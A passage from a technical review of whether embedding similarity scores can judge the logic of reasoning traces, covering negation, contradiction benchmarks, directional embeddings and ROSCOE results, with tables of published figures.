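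High scores with both leave less room for a difference. The directions c + n and c − n are at right angles, and p has length 1, so a large component along c + n leaves only a small one along c − n. If s is the average of the premises' two scores and r is c · n, the limit becomes

|p · c − p · n| ≤ √(2 − 2r) × √(1 − 2s²/(1 + r))

For r = 0.98, an average score of 0.8 lowers the limit from 0.20 to 0.12, and an average of 0.9 lowers it to 0.09.

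Second, the difference reaches these limits only if the rest of p lies entirely along c − n. An embedding with 3,072 entries has many other directions, which can represent subject, style and other details. A random direction typically has a component of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, along any chosen line. With r = 0.98, this would produce a difference of about 0.004. Real premises are not random, but a difference close to the limit would require the model to represent this one distinction very strongly.

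A small difference in similarity scores can still be useful if it is consistent. An evaluator could compare a trace with both "Ana misses the ferry" and "Ana catches the ferry" and choose the one with the higher score. If the supported answer always scored 0.01 higher, this method would always be right. A fixed threshold is much harder to get right because it would have to fall between the two scores for every question, and the scores may be very close together and vary with topic, length and wording.

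The same derivation applies to errors in the trace. If p′ is the embedding of a trace with one wrong number, then

|p · c − p′ · c| ≤ ‖p − p′‖

If the sound and faulty traces have a cosine similarity of 0.99, their similarities to any answer can differ by at most √0.02, or about 0.14. The evaluator normally has only one trace and no corrected copy to compare it with, so it can't simply choose the higher score.

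### Embeddings with a direction

One reply is that embeddings don't have to be points, and that the comparison doesn't have to be a cosine. Vilnis and McCallum represent each word as a Gaussian distribution, which has a centre and a spread. They compare distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and spreads σ₁ and σ₂, it is

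D(1 ‖ 2) = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₂²) − 1/2

If a narrow distribution has a spread of 1 and a wide one has a spread of 2, the divergence is 0.32 from the narrow to the wide and 0.81 in the other direction. A narrow distribution for "dog" can therefore fit inside a wide one for "animal", but the wide one doesn't fit inside the narrow one.

Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, extended the idea to sentences with GaussCSE. They reversed the nesting, so that the premise has the wider distribution and contains the hypothesis. Their score is 1/(1 + D), where D is the divergence from hypothesis to premise. In the example above, the score would be 0.76 in the correct direction and 0.55 in the other. They trained the model to distinguish the two directions by using reversed entailment pairs as negatives. The table shows average accuracy on three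 NLI datasets for models based on BERT.

| Method | Which sentence entails the other? | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| GaussCSE | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| GaussCSE without reversed pairs | 63.7% | 78.6% |
| SimCSE with cosine similarity | Not tested | 79.8% |
| Choosing the longer sentence | 81.5% | Not tested |

Reversed pairs made a large difference to how well GaussCSE identified the direction of entailment, but it was no better than cosine similarity at detecting entailment. The direction test used only pairs in which one sentence did entail the other. An evaluator of reasoning traces already knows which text is the premise and mainly needs to know whether it entails the conclusion. GaussCSE could help when an answer states more than its trace, but these results give little reason to expect it to catch other faults better than SimCSE.

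SimCSE scored 79.8 percent, so cosine similarity can help identify entailment when the training includes contradictions and the evaluator tunes the threshold on similar data. But the task combined neutral pairs and contradictions into one class. In two of the three datasets, about a third of the pairs are entailments, so labelling every pair "not entailment" would be right about two-thirds of the time. SimCSE scored 75.0 and 78.2 percent on those two datasets.

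*Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (Vulić and Mrkšić, 2017) presents LEAR, a method that adjusts word vectors so that broader concepts have longer ones. In one version, "terrier" has length 0.87, "dog" 2.64 and "animal" 11.91. LEAR compares two words by adding the cosine distance between their vectors to a term based on the difference in length. An evaluator who used only the cosine would lose the information about the direction of entailment, because cosine ignores length.

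LEAR learned this order from about 1.5 million word pairs in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. But the order between two words doesn't by itself determine which sentence entails the other, because negation reverses the direction. "Ana has a terrier" entails "Ana has a dog", but "Ana has no dog" entails "Ana has no terrier". A method for comparing sentences has to account for this reversal.

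Box embeddings represent texts as regions and measure how much of one region lies inside another. If a box of area 6 lies inside a box of area 20, the larger box contains all of the smaller one, but the smaller covers only 30 percent of the larger. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, warns that these boxes are hard to learn in many dimensions because their volumes approach zero. A box with sides of 0.9 has an area of 0.81 in two dimensions but a volume of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 300.

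A method can also use ordinary vectors but more of them. *AWE* (2018) proposes separate word vectors for premises and hypotheses. *Multi-facet Universal Schema* (2021) describes giving each text several vectors, finding the best match for each of one text's vectors among the other's, and averaging the results. A specific premise often has details with no match in a more general hypothesis, so the average depends on which text's vectors are being matched.

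All these methods show that the objection about symmetry applies to cosine similarity and other symmetric comparisons, not to every use of embeddings. But a directional score can still be wrong about whether a particular entailment holds, and scoring one sentence at a time still separates premises that support a conclusion only when combined. The proof about the two ferry passengers also does not depend on similarity being symmetric.

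### Do the vectors lack logic, or does the comparison ignore it?

A second reply is that embeddings may contain logical information that cosine similarity does not capture. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similarity Is Not Logic* with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. They ranked photographs by their similarity to phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog". A photograph with the named object outranked one without it about 88 percent of the time, so CLIP was good at detecting objects. But the positive and negated phrases produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94.

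Given the text "no X", a model should rank photographs without X above photographs with it. CLIP ordered such pairs correctly 11.2 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. Five versions of CLIP that were trained further, most of them to handle negation, scored between 9.3 and 19.0 percent.

Alshehri and colleagues tested whether the text embeddings represented negation by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The directions were similar for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking photographs by this direction alone was correct 70 percent of the time, so the embeddings did represent negation. But adding "not" had very little effect on the full score. Under the bound above, it could change a score by at most 0.31, the average length of the difference vectors. On average, it lowered the scores of photographs containing the object by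 only 0.017 and raised those of the others by 0.008.

They also split each phrase's embedding into a part built from the embeddings of the named objects and a remainder. The object part dominated the score, so a phrase with two objects scored close to the average of the scores for each object alone. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on negated phrases from 12 to about 66 percent. This did not work for "neither A nor B", because the remainder itself ranked photographs correctly only 17 percent of the time. How the embeddings are compared therefore explains much of the failure on simple negation, but not all failures of logic.

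Their remedy applies the logic outside the embeddings. A language model first splits a phrase into objects and operators. CLIP then estimates the probability p that each object is present, and a formula replaces p with 1 − p for a negated object before combining the results. For "no X", this step alone raised accuracy to 88.7 percent, about as accurate as CLIP is at detecting the object. The full method also keeps part of the original similarity score. On a test of choosing which of two captions fits an image, it scored 85.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for plain CLIP and 73.2 percent for the best version with further training.

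This is good evidence that embeddings can contain the relevant information even when their similarity score is poor. A different comparison, or a small classifier trained on both embeddings, might recover it. However, the experiments mainly cover simple operators applied to one or two visible objects, and they compare text with images instead of text with text.

Scoring a negated claim by subtracting similarity to the original claim from 1 is also harder with reasoning traces than with images. A photograph without a dog usually contains nothing that resembles one, so low similarity to "dog" is reasonable evidence that the dog is absent. But a trace that rejects a claim can still closely resemble it. A trace containing "Ana does not catch the ferry" is similar to "Ana catches the ferry", so subtracting that similarity from 1 gives a low score, which wrongly suggests that the trace doesn't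 support "Ana does not catch the ferry".

In the ferry problem, an external program would also have to extract the times, add 40 minutes to 8:30 and compare the result with 9:00. The embeddings could help it find the relevant sentences, but the program itself would have to check whether those sentences support the answer.

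## How do embedding models score contradictions and reversals?

Two sentences can be closely related and still contradict each other. *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) treats relatedness and entailment as separate questions. Its dataset, SICK, has about 10,000 pairs of English sentences. Crowd workers rated each pair's relatedness on a five-point scale and labelled the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

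Agreement with human similarity ratings is a poor guide to how an embedding model handles contradiction. On STS-B, a standard set of such ratings, scores from all-mpnet-base-v2 correlate slightly better with the human ratings than those from multilingual-e5 (0.86 versus 0.85). But multilingual-e5 does much better on SemAntoNeg, a multiple-choice test that combines negations with antonyms. For example, a question might give "The door is open" and require the model to place it closer to "The door is not closed" than to "The door is closed" or "The door is not open". Multilingual-e5 was right 69 percent of the time, while all-mpnet-base-v2 was right only 31 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

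### Negations that outscore paraphrases

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of embedding model on 1.7 million biomedical articles. The best single model's scores correlated at 0.82 with experts' ratings of 100 sentence pairs. Blagec and colleagues then made contradictory pairs by hand from some of these sentences, using either a negation or an antonym. The table compares the average cosine similarity of these pairs with that of pairs experts had rated highly similar.

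| Model | Highly similar (11 pairs) | Negated (13 pairs) | Antonym (7 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent2vec | 0.706 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Skip-thoughts | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DM version | 0.652 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DBOW version | 0.568 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| fastText, CBOW version | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| fastText, skip-gram version | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

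All six models scored the contradictory pairs higher on average than the highly similar pairs, though for fastText the gap was less than 0.01 when the contradiction was a negation. Blagec and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they had so few pairs. The models are also old, and some just pool the vectors of a sentence's words, so one extra word has little effect.

A newer model can also score a negated sentence as closer to the original than a near-paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli et al., 2026) gives an example from SONAR, which embeds sentences from many languages in one space. A 44-word sentence begins by stating that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98.

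This is a single example, and the comparison isn't quite fair. The near-paraphrase adds two words and the negation only one, so a measure of wording alone would rank them the same way. The negated sentence also doesn't strictly contradict the original, since funding that may be available may also be unavailable. But the original and its negation would leave a grant applicant with different expectations, and a threshold that accepted the paraphrase would accept the negation too.

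Cosine similarity can also do well, as it did in Kersting and colleagues' larger experiment. They had a language model rewrite sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping the meaning or reversing or distorting it. They then measured the cosine distance from each rewritten passage to the closest passage in a database of the regulations, and these distances separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random example from one group above one from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the instructions for faithful rewrites asked for "only a slight wording change", while some of the altered sentences had to change the meaning radically. The altered sentences could therefore differ much more in wording as well as in meaning, which made the task easier.

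### Matching the wording

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) argues that this kind of mismatch affects many tests of negation. People usually reverse a statement by adding or changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "Ana catches the ferry" and "Ana misses the ferry" share three of five words, an index of 0.6. "Ana catches the ferry" and "She gets to the dock in time" share one of ten, an index of 0.1. In Frias's material, the index with the original averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

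In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested four embedding models on sets of three chatbot requests. One set might contain "I want to order a pizza", "I need pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza". In other sets, the second request was only a hint, such as "I am really hungry". The researchers compared the requests in two ways.

| Comparison | Correct when the second request is direct | Correct when it is a hint |
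|---|---|---|
| Is the original closer to the second request than to the negation? | 19–24% | 2–4% |
| Is the second request closer to the original than to the negation? | 84–88% | 67–71% |

The texts are the same in both rows. The first comparison is between a nearly identical negation and a differently worded request, and the models did far worse than the 50 percent expected by chance. In the second, the two candidates are "I want to order a pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza". Their wording is almost the same, so neither has much of an advantage, and the models usually ranked the right one higher. Human annotators judged that 9 of the 59 generated negations still conveyed the original intent, but that is too few to explain such a large difference.

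The second comparison resembles scoring one reasoning trace against both an answer and its opposite, which can work even where a fixed threshold fails.

Frias tested the effect of wording directly, by writing four variants of each original text. A set about ferries might look like this:

| Compared with "Do not board without a ticket" | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same instruction** | "Never board without a ticket" | "Passengers have to pay before they get on" |
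| **Opposite instruction** | "Do board without a ticket" | "Passengers can get on first and pay later" |

Frias used nine configurations of seven embedding models to score 80 pairs, in ten sets for each of two tasks. One task was to recognise whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to recognise whether a rewritten text kept a constraint.

When similarly worded reversals were compared with differently worded paraphrases, AUROC was 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.82 when the pairs compared had similar amounts of shared wording. The two strongest models, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 at separating reversals from paraphrases that shared as many words with the original.

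These results weaken the claim that embeddings cannot represent negation. They also suggest another explanation for Blagec and colleagues' result, since a hand-made negation probably keeps more of the original wording than a paraphrase taken from another article. But Frias had only ten pairs in each cell, and one model generated them all. Bge's best score of 0.90 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00.

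Choosing a threshold was much harder than ranking matched pairs. The best thresholds for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 (median 0.26). Frias also tried five thresholds from existing software and published recommendations, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-meaning and opposite-meaning pairs, was 0.525, where chance is 0.5. The highest was 0.70.

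One of these thresholds comes from LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models. It includes an evaluator that accepts an answer if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the reference answer's embedding. On Frias's pairs, this evaluator accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Anyone who evaluates reasoning traces with one cutoff for every question faces the same difficulty.

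### Swapped roles, changed numbers and weaker obligations

Negation is only one way to change a sentence's meaning without changing many words. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and turns the result back into a sentence. The five possible edits are adding a negation, swapping two participants, removing a detail, replacing a word with its antonym, and replacing a word with a broader term.

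Li and colleagues built a test of whether an embedding model places a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to an altered version that contradicts it. They started with pairs of paraphrases and altered one sentence in each, which produced about 13,200 sets of three sentences. They kept an altered version only if an NLI model classified it as contradicting the original with more than 90 percent confidence. Two people checked 200 samples and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98 percent of them.

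Frias measured other kinds of change in a deployed system that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Li and colleagues report the share of cases in which the altered sentence fooled the embedding models, so lower is better, whereas Frias reports AUROCs for separating altered instructions from faithful rewrites, so higher is better. The first AUROC comes from the project's own texts and the second from texts written in a separate session.

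| Change | Example | Share that fooled the models (Li and colleagues) | AUROC (Frias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The snake bites" → "The snake does not bite" | 29% | 0.43, 0.44 |
| Swapped roles | "The snake bites the tiger" → "The tiger bites the snake" | 21% | – |
| Broader term | "The snake bites" → "The animal bites" | About 9% | – |
| Number or unit | "Wait 10 minutes" → "Wait 40 minutes" | – | 0.16, 0.07 |
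| Weaker obligation | "You must wait" → "You should wait" | – | 0.00, 0.13 |
| Deleted constraint | "Wait here until 9:00" → "Wait here" | – | 0.48, 0.47 |

Swapping the roles in a sentence can change its meaning without changing which words it contains. A model that only averaged fixed word vectors would give "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" the same embedding, with a cosine of exactly 1, so it would fail Li and colleagues' test whenever the paraphrase used different words. The failure rate of 21 percent therefore suggests that the models tested do represent who does what to whom, though not reliably. Neither set of results has a separate figure for the similar change of reversing a cause and its effect, as in "The delay caused the queue" and "The queue caused the delay", or for swapping quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

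The low figure for broader terms is weak evidence about answers that are merely more general or more specific than their traces. Many substitutions of a broader term don't contradict the original, as "The snake bites" entails "The animal bites", and the filter would have removed them. The remaining cases are more like Li and colleagues' example of replacing "penguins" with "birds" in "Penguins can't fly", which makes the sentence false.

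Frias's system raises an alarm when the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewrite falls below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 altered instructions, whose similarities ranged from 0.83 to 0.9997. One clinical instruction changed from withholding a study drug from participants with chest tightness to giving it to them, yet the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. The system raised no false alarms on 15 faithful rewrites, but only because it accepted every rewrite.

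Changing the threshold would not have helped much. An AUROC of 0.07 means that instructions with a changed number nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would reject most of the faithful rewrites first. However, the 56 alterations covered several kinds of change, so each figure is based on few examples. The system's embedding model also performed at about chance when Frias matched the wording, so the very low AUROCs for numbers and obligations probably reflect how little text these edits change, rather than a special difficulty with numbers.

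Other models respond to a single changed word. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compares embeddings from large language models with older ones, and measures the angle between a sentence's embeddings before and after a change. Replacing a word with an antonym increased the angle for every model, and adding a negation also produced relatively large angles. The angles for both changes were still smaller than expected, perhaps because the sentences shared so many words.

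### Does training on negation solve the problem?

Developers can train embedding models to be more sensitive to these changes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues used a language model to generate requests that matched or contradicted an intent, and added them to a model's contrastive training. This consistently improved the model's results on the sets of three requests, but slightly affected how well it classified and clustered requests. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, also find that search models do worse on queries with negation, and supply two datasets for further training.

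A cheaper method leaves the embedding model alone and changes how much each entry of the embedding counts. It needs a set of training examples to estimate how much each entry k helps to separate paraphrases from negations. If v̄ₖ is that contribution, scaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

The number a controls the strength of the adjustment. If a is 0, all the weights are equal and the result is ordinary cosine similarity. If a is 2, the most useful entry has e² (about 7.4) times the weight of an entry that contributes nothing. The evaluator multiplies each embedding by these weights and then calculates the cosine as usual.

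The first test of this method used the STS-B pairs with the highest human similarity ratings and measured whether each model placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. The second test used SemAntoNeg, with weights learned from either the simple negations in STS-B or 200 of SemAntoNeg's own examples. The table shows average accuracy. The starting accuracy for SemAntoNeg differs slightly between columns because the last column covers only part of the benchmark.

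| Models | STS-B negations, STS-B weights | SemAntoNeg, STS-B weights | SemAntoNeg, its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general-purpose models | 77.3% → 81.9% | 58.6% → 61.0% | 59.2% → 73.7% |
| Two earlier sentence models | 72.6% → 76.5% | 33.3% → 35.8% | 33.8% → 45.1% |
| Three models built on large language models | Not tested | Not tested | 65.1% → 77.0% |

Even without the weights, the general-purpose models did much better than chance, which is 50 percent on the first test and 33 percent on the second. The best, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, is built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. It scored 81.8 percent on SemAntoNeg without the weights and 87.4 percent with weights from 200 examples. SFR-Embedding-2_R, also built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored only 58.5 percent without the weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

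The weights reduced performance on other tasks only slightly. Those from STS-B lowered the general-purpose models' average correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.866 to 0.857. The weights from SemAntoNeg were more effective, but the equivalent drop can't be measured on that dataset because it has no similarity ratings. An evaluator can avoid the loss by using the weights only where negation matters and the original embeddings elsewhere. Changing the training itself can reduce performance more, as Wang and colleagues found when they treated negated sentences as ordinary negatives.

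The gains carried over poorly to a different kind of change. For the general-purpose models, weights learned from simple negation improved accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points, compared with 14.5 points for weights learned from SemAntoNeg itself. Increasing the number of SemAntoNeg examples from 200 to 1,000 added less than two points. An evaluator therefore seems to need the right kind of examples more than a large number of them. Both tests concern negation and opposites, so improving on them is weak evidence that a model would detect a wrong number or a swapped role in a reasoning trace.

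Frias found similar problems with two simple repairs to the instruction checker. The first replaced its embedding model with mxbai, one of the best at recognising reversals in pairs with matched wording. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.49 on the project's own texts and 0.43 on the separately written ones. The second predicted whether the meaning had changed from both cosine similarity and the Jaccard index, to allow for shared wording. Frias predicted that this would work, but it scored 0.75 on the project's own texts and only 0.53 on the separately written ones. Faithful rewrites had Jaccard indexes between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second, so the amount of shared wording no longer indicated meaning in the same way.

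## How well do similarity scores detect faulty reasoning?

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), one of the most detailed attempts to grade reasoning by similarity, is a set of 18 scores for reasoning traces. Some use embeddings, some use an NLI model, and the rest measure grammar and fluency. In the original tests, the embedding scores usually beat the NLI scores, but most of their advantage came from detecting errors that do not affect whether the reasoning supports the answer.

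### What ROSCOE compares

The basic calculation takes one step of the trace, hᵢ, and finds the most similar sentence in the problem, s:

r-align(hᵢ → s) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

Adding 1 to the cosine and halving the result puts the score between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to a correct ferry trace, using invented cosines.

| Step | "The ferry leaves at 9:00" | "The drive takes 40 minutes" | "Ana leaves home at 8:30" | "Does Ana catch the ferry?" | r-align |
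|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana leaves at 8:30 and drives for 40 minutes" | 0.40 | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "She reaches the dock at 9:10" | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "Ana misses the ferry" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.90 |

The steps average 0.87. ROSCOE calls this average Faithfulness-Step, using "faithfulness" in yet another sense, closeness to the text of the problem. Suppose the trace instead has Ana reaching the dock at 8:50 and catching the ferry. The second step might still score 0.80, and the last might rise to 0.95 because it almost repeats the question. The faulty trace would then average 0.88, slightly more than the correct one.

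The formula measures how well each step is grounded in the problem, not whether the steps support the answer. The step that calculates the arrival time scores lowest because it adds something new. A trace containing only the three copied facts and a guessed answer would score 1 on each copied sentence and at least 0.97 overall, whatever the answer was.

Four of ROSCOE's other scores matter for the results:

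- Info-Chain embeds the whole trace and the whole problem and compares the two.
- Repetition-Step finds the two most similar steps in the trace, and gives a lower score the more similar they are.
- Self-Consistency uses an NLI model to find the two steps most likely to contradict each other, and subtracts that probability from 1.
- Source-Consistency does the same for a step and a sentence of the problem.

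Both of ROSCOE's NLI scores measure only contradiction between pairs of sentences. Neither tests whether the steps together entail the answer, so ROSCOE compares similarity with a limited use of NLI.

### Results on deliberately damaged traces

Golovneva and colleagues took written solutions from six datasets and damaged half of them using 12 kinds of changes, such as duplicating, removing or negating a step, inserting a step from another solution, or changing a number. They used Somers' D to measure how well each score separated damaged solutions from intact ones. Across pairs of one intact and one damaged solution, Somers' D is the share in which the intact one scores higher minus the share in which the damaged one does. A value of 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Without ties, 0.5 means that the intact solution scores higher in 75 percent of pairs.

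The table shows the best result for each of the two groups of embedding scores, the error that produced it, and the best NLI result.

| Dataset | Best embedding scores | Errors they detected | Best NLI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC (common sense) | 1.000, 1.000 | Duplicated step (both) | 0.793 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 0.971, 0.982 | Duplicated step (both) | 0.424 |
| MATH (contest problems) | 0.939, 0.924 | Duplicated step (both) | 0.331 |
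| EntailmentBank (science) | 0.919, 0.955 | Duplicated step, negated step | 0.917 |
| ASDIV (arithmetic) | 0.879, 0.857 | Wrong operations (both) | 0.771 |
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 0.763, 0.624 | Inserted step, duplicated step | 0.289 |

The embedding scores performed best on every dataset, although only narrowly on EntailmentBank. But Golovneva and colleagues report the highest value across all types of error, and duplicated steps account for 8 of the 12 embedding results. A duplicated step is easy to find because its cosine with the original is 1. It is also harmless, because repeating a point doesn't weaken an argument's support for its conclusion.

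A score that detects one type of error perfectly can fail completely on another. On EQASC, Repetition-Step had a Somers' D of 1 for duplicated steps and −1 for removed steps, so every solution with a missing step outscored every complete one. This is probably because EQASC solutions are very short. If a two-step solution loses a step, no pair of steps remains to compare, and the solution is scored as free of repetition.

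### What fine-tuning added

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned the embedding model, a version of SimCSE, on separate examples from the same six datasets, plus a seventh. The model learned to place each problem close to its correct solution and far from a damaged version of that solution. They used the same rules to damage solutions for training as for the test.

The table shows how much this mattered for negated steps, giving Somers' D for Info-Chain with three embedding models. ASDIV is missing because its solutions are single equations.

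| Dataset | all-mpnet-base-v2 | SimCSE | SimCSE with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC | 0.059 | 0.379 | 0.967 |
| EntailmentBank | 0.040 | 0.524 | 0.955 |
| AQUA | 0.049 | 0.153 | 0.933 |
| MATH | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.777 |
| ProofWriter | −0.001 | 0.045 | 0.462 |

With all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose model, Info-Chain barely distinguished solutions with a negated step from intact ones. It did better with ordinary SimCSE, perhaps because that model's original training used contradictions as negatives. It improved again after SimCSE was trained further, and then outperformed Source-Consistency, which scored between 0.22 and 0.86 on the same errors. The pattern was the same for shuffled steps in EntailmentBank, where Somers' D was 0.07 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.94 with the further-trained SimCSE.

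This supports the view that embeddings can represent much more logical information than ordinary cosine similarity captures. But a model trained on thousands of labelled errors is closer to an error classifier than to a general measure of similarity. An evaluator who uses a standard embedding model will probably get results like those in the first two columns.

### Errors that models make themselves

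Damaged solutions are only a stand-in for real mistakes, so Golovneva and colleagues also had five experts label errors in traces written by language models. On GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, the best result in the group containing Info-Chain and Repetition-Step was 0.514, from Repetition-Step on redundancy, meaning steps that the answer does not require. The best NLI result was 0.345, from Self-Consistency on a different error, steps that contradict facts in the problem.

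The table gives Somers' D for each common type of error in the 200 GSM8K traces, using the specially trained embeddings. Asterisks mark results that differ significantly from zero.

| Error | Traces with the error | Repetition-Step | Info-Chain | Faithfulness-Step | Self-Consistency (NLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.222* | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.223* |
| Lack of common knowledge | 58 | 0.168 | 0.059 | 0.097 | 0.177 |
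| Faulty logic | 57 | 0.152 | 0.103 | −0.024 | 0.219* |
| Contradicts the problem | 56 | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.014 | 0.345* |
| Redundancy | 13 | 0.514* | 0.385* | −0.019 | 0.354 |

Faulty logic is the category closest to a lack of support, because it includes conclusions that the earlier steps do not justify. None of the three embedding scores detected it reliably. Info-Chain had separated negated steps almost perfectly on some datasets, but its 0.103 here means that it ranked a sound trace above an illogical one only about 55 percent of the time. Its special training apparently taught the model to recognise artificial errors but not the mistakes that language models make. The NLI score ranked the sound trace higher about 61 percent of the time, which is better but still weak.

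This group of embedding scores did best at detecting redundancy on all five human-judged datasets. Redundancy, like a duplicated step, rarely affects whether the reasoning supports its conclusion. The GSM8K figure is also imprecise because only 13 traces had the error. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, by a standard approximation.

Repetition can still be a useful warning sign. With ordinary SimCSE embeddings, Repetition-Step had a Somers' D of 0.322 for the experts' overall quality ratings, slightly above Self-Consistency's 0.283. It also did better on missing steps, at 0.354 against 0.223. Language models of that period often repeated themselves when they failed to make progress, so repetition may have been a symptom of other problems. The text's predictability under GPT-2 was about as informative. More predictable traces tended to be worse, with a Somers' D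 of −0.332 for overall quality. These relationships may not hold for newer models, which often repeat and recheck correct work.

Even when a score ranks traces well, an evaluator still needs a threshold to decide which ones to reject. Golovneva and colleagues found that thresholds did not transfer between datasets. On EntailmentBank, an Info-Chain threshold of about 0.95 separated solutions with duplicated steps from intact ones. On EQASC, the same threshold would have rejected almost all solutions, including intact ones. Other automatic scores they tested had the same problem, which resembles the large differences between thresholds that Frias found for sentence pairs.

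### Does similarity to the conclusion show which steps matter?

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, compared each reasoning step with the model's conclusion rather than with the problem. Two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote 64 traces for 60 questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. Liao and colleagues started a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. The first step had the highest average cosine similarity to the conclusion, and the average fell gradually over later steps.

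They concluded that the first step is pivotal in setting the direction of the reasoning. But the curve would look much the same if the first step had no special influence, because a first step usually introduces the problem and works through the main approach, and a conclusion usually summarises both. Later steps check details or try other methods, so they share less vocabulary with the conclusion even when one of them corrects a decisive mistake.

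The embedding model may have added to the effect. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off a text after the first 256 word pieces. In a related set that Liao and colleagues built, first steps had between 344 and 3,928 tokens. Unless they changed the default, the curve mostly reflects how similar the beginnings of the steps are, and a first step often begins by restating the problem.

Their other experiments are much better evidence of influence. In one, the model had to answer after its first step alone. When that early answer was wrong, the final answer was 40 percent less accurate on average, and the correctness of the two answers correlated at 0.60. Question difficulty could explain some of this, but the gap remained within groups of easier and harder questions.

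In the next experiment, Liao and colleagues changed the reasoning directly. They took a correct conclusion, removed the sentences that presented the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they also changed the answer wherever it still appeared, by adding or subtracting 1 or 10. The model then continued from "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy after the correct first step | Accuracy after the altered first step |
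|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

So the final answer depended heavily on a number in the first step. A similarity score would probably have missed the change, because two long texts that differ only in a number have very similar embeddings.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of error. Liao and colleagues also collected 53 hard questions with flawed first steps that a model had written itself. Starting from the flawed step lowered most models' accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points but did not affect the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. An altered near-complete solution may mislead a model more because the rest of it looks right.

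### When similarity predicts accuracy for the wrong reason

*Thinking Aloud* (Betz, Richardson and Voigt, 2021) tested whether GPT-2 solved logic problems better after writing text about them. Each problem gave one fact and several rules, such as "If someone is green, then they are loud", and asked which of three statements followed. The study then measured the cosine similarity of GPT-2's text to the problem, which it called faithfulness, and to the correct answer.

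On the simpler problems, accuracy rose with the text's similarity to the problem. With one method of generating the text, the 7 percent of texts most similar to the problem raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over writing nothing. Similarity seemed to have no effect on problems that required contraposition, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". In one such problem, Lily is blue, blue people are careful, careful people are loud, and people who are not generous are not loud. It follows that Lily is loud and, by contraposition, that she is generous.

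Every mention of generosity in that problem says "not generous", so the correct conclusion looks like a departure from the text. When Betz and colleagues checked the data by hand, they found that texts faithful to the problem did help with contraposition too, and concluded that the cosine had failed to reflect what the rules implied. A researcher who relied on the cosine alone would have misjudged whether good reasoning helped the model.

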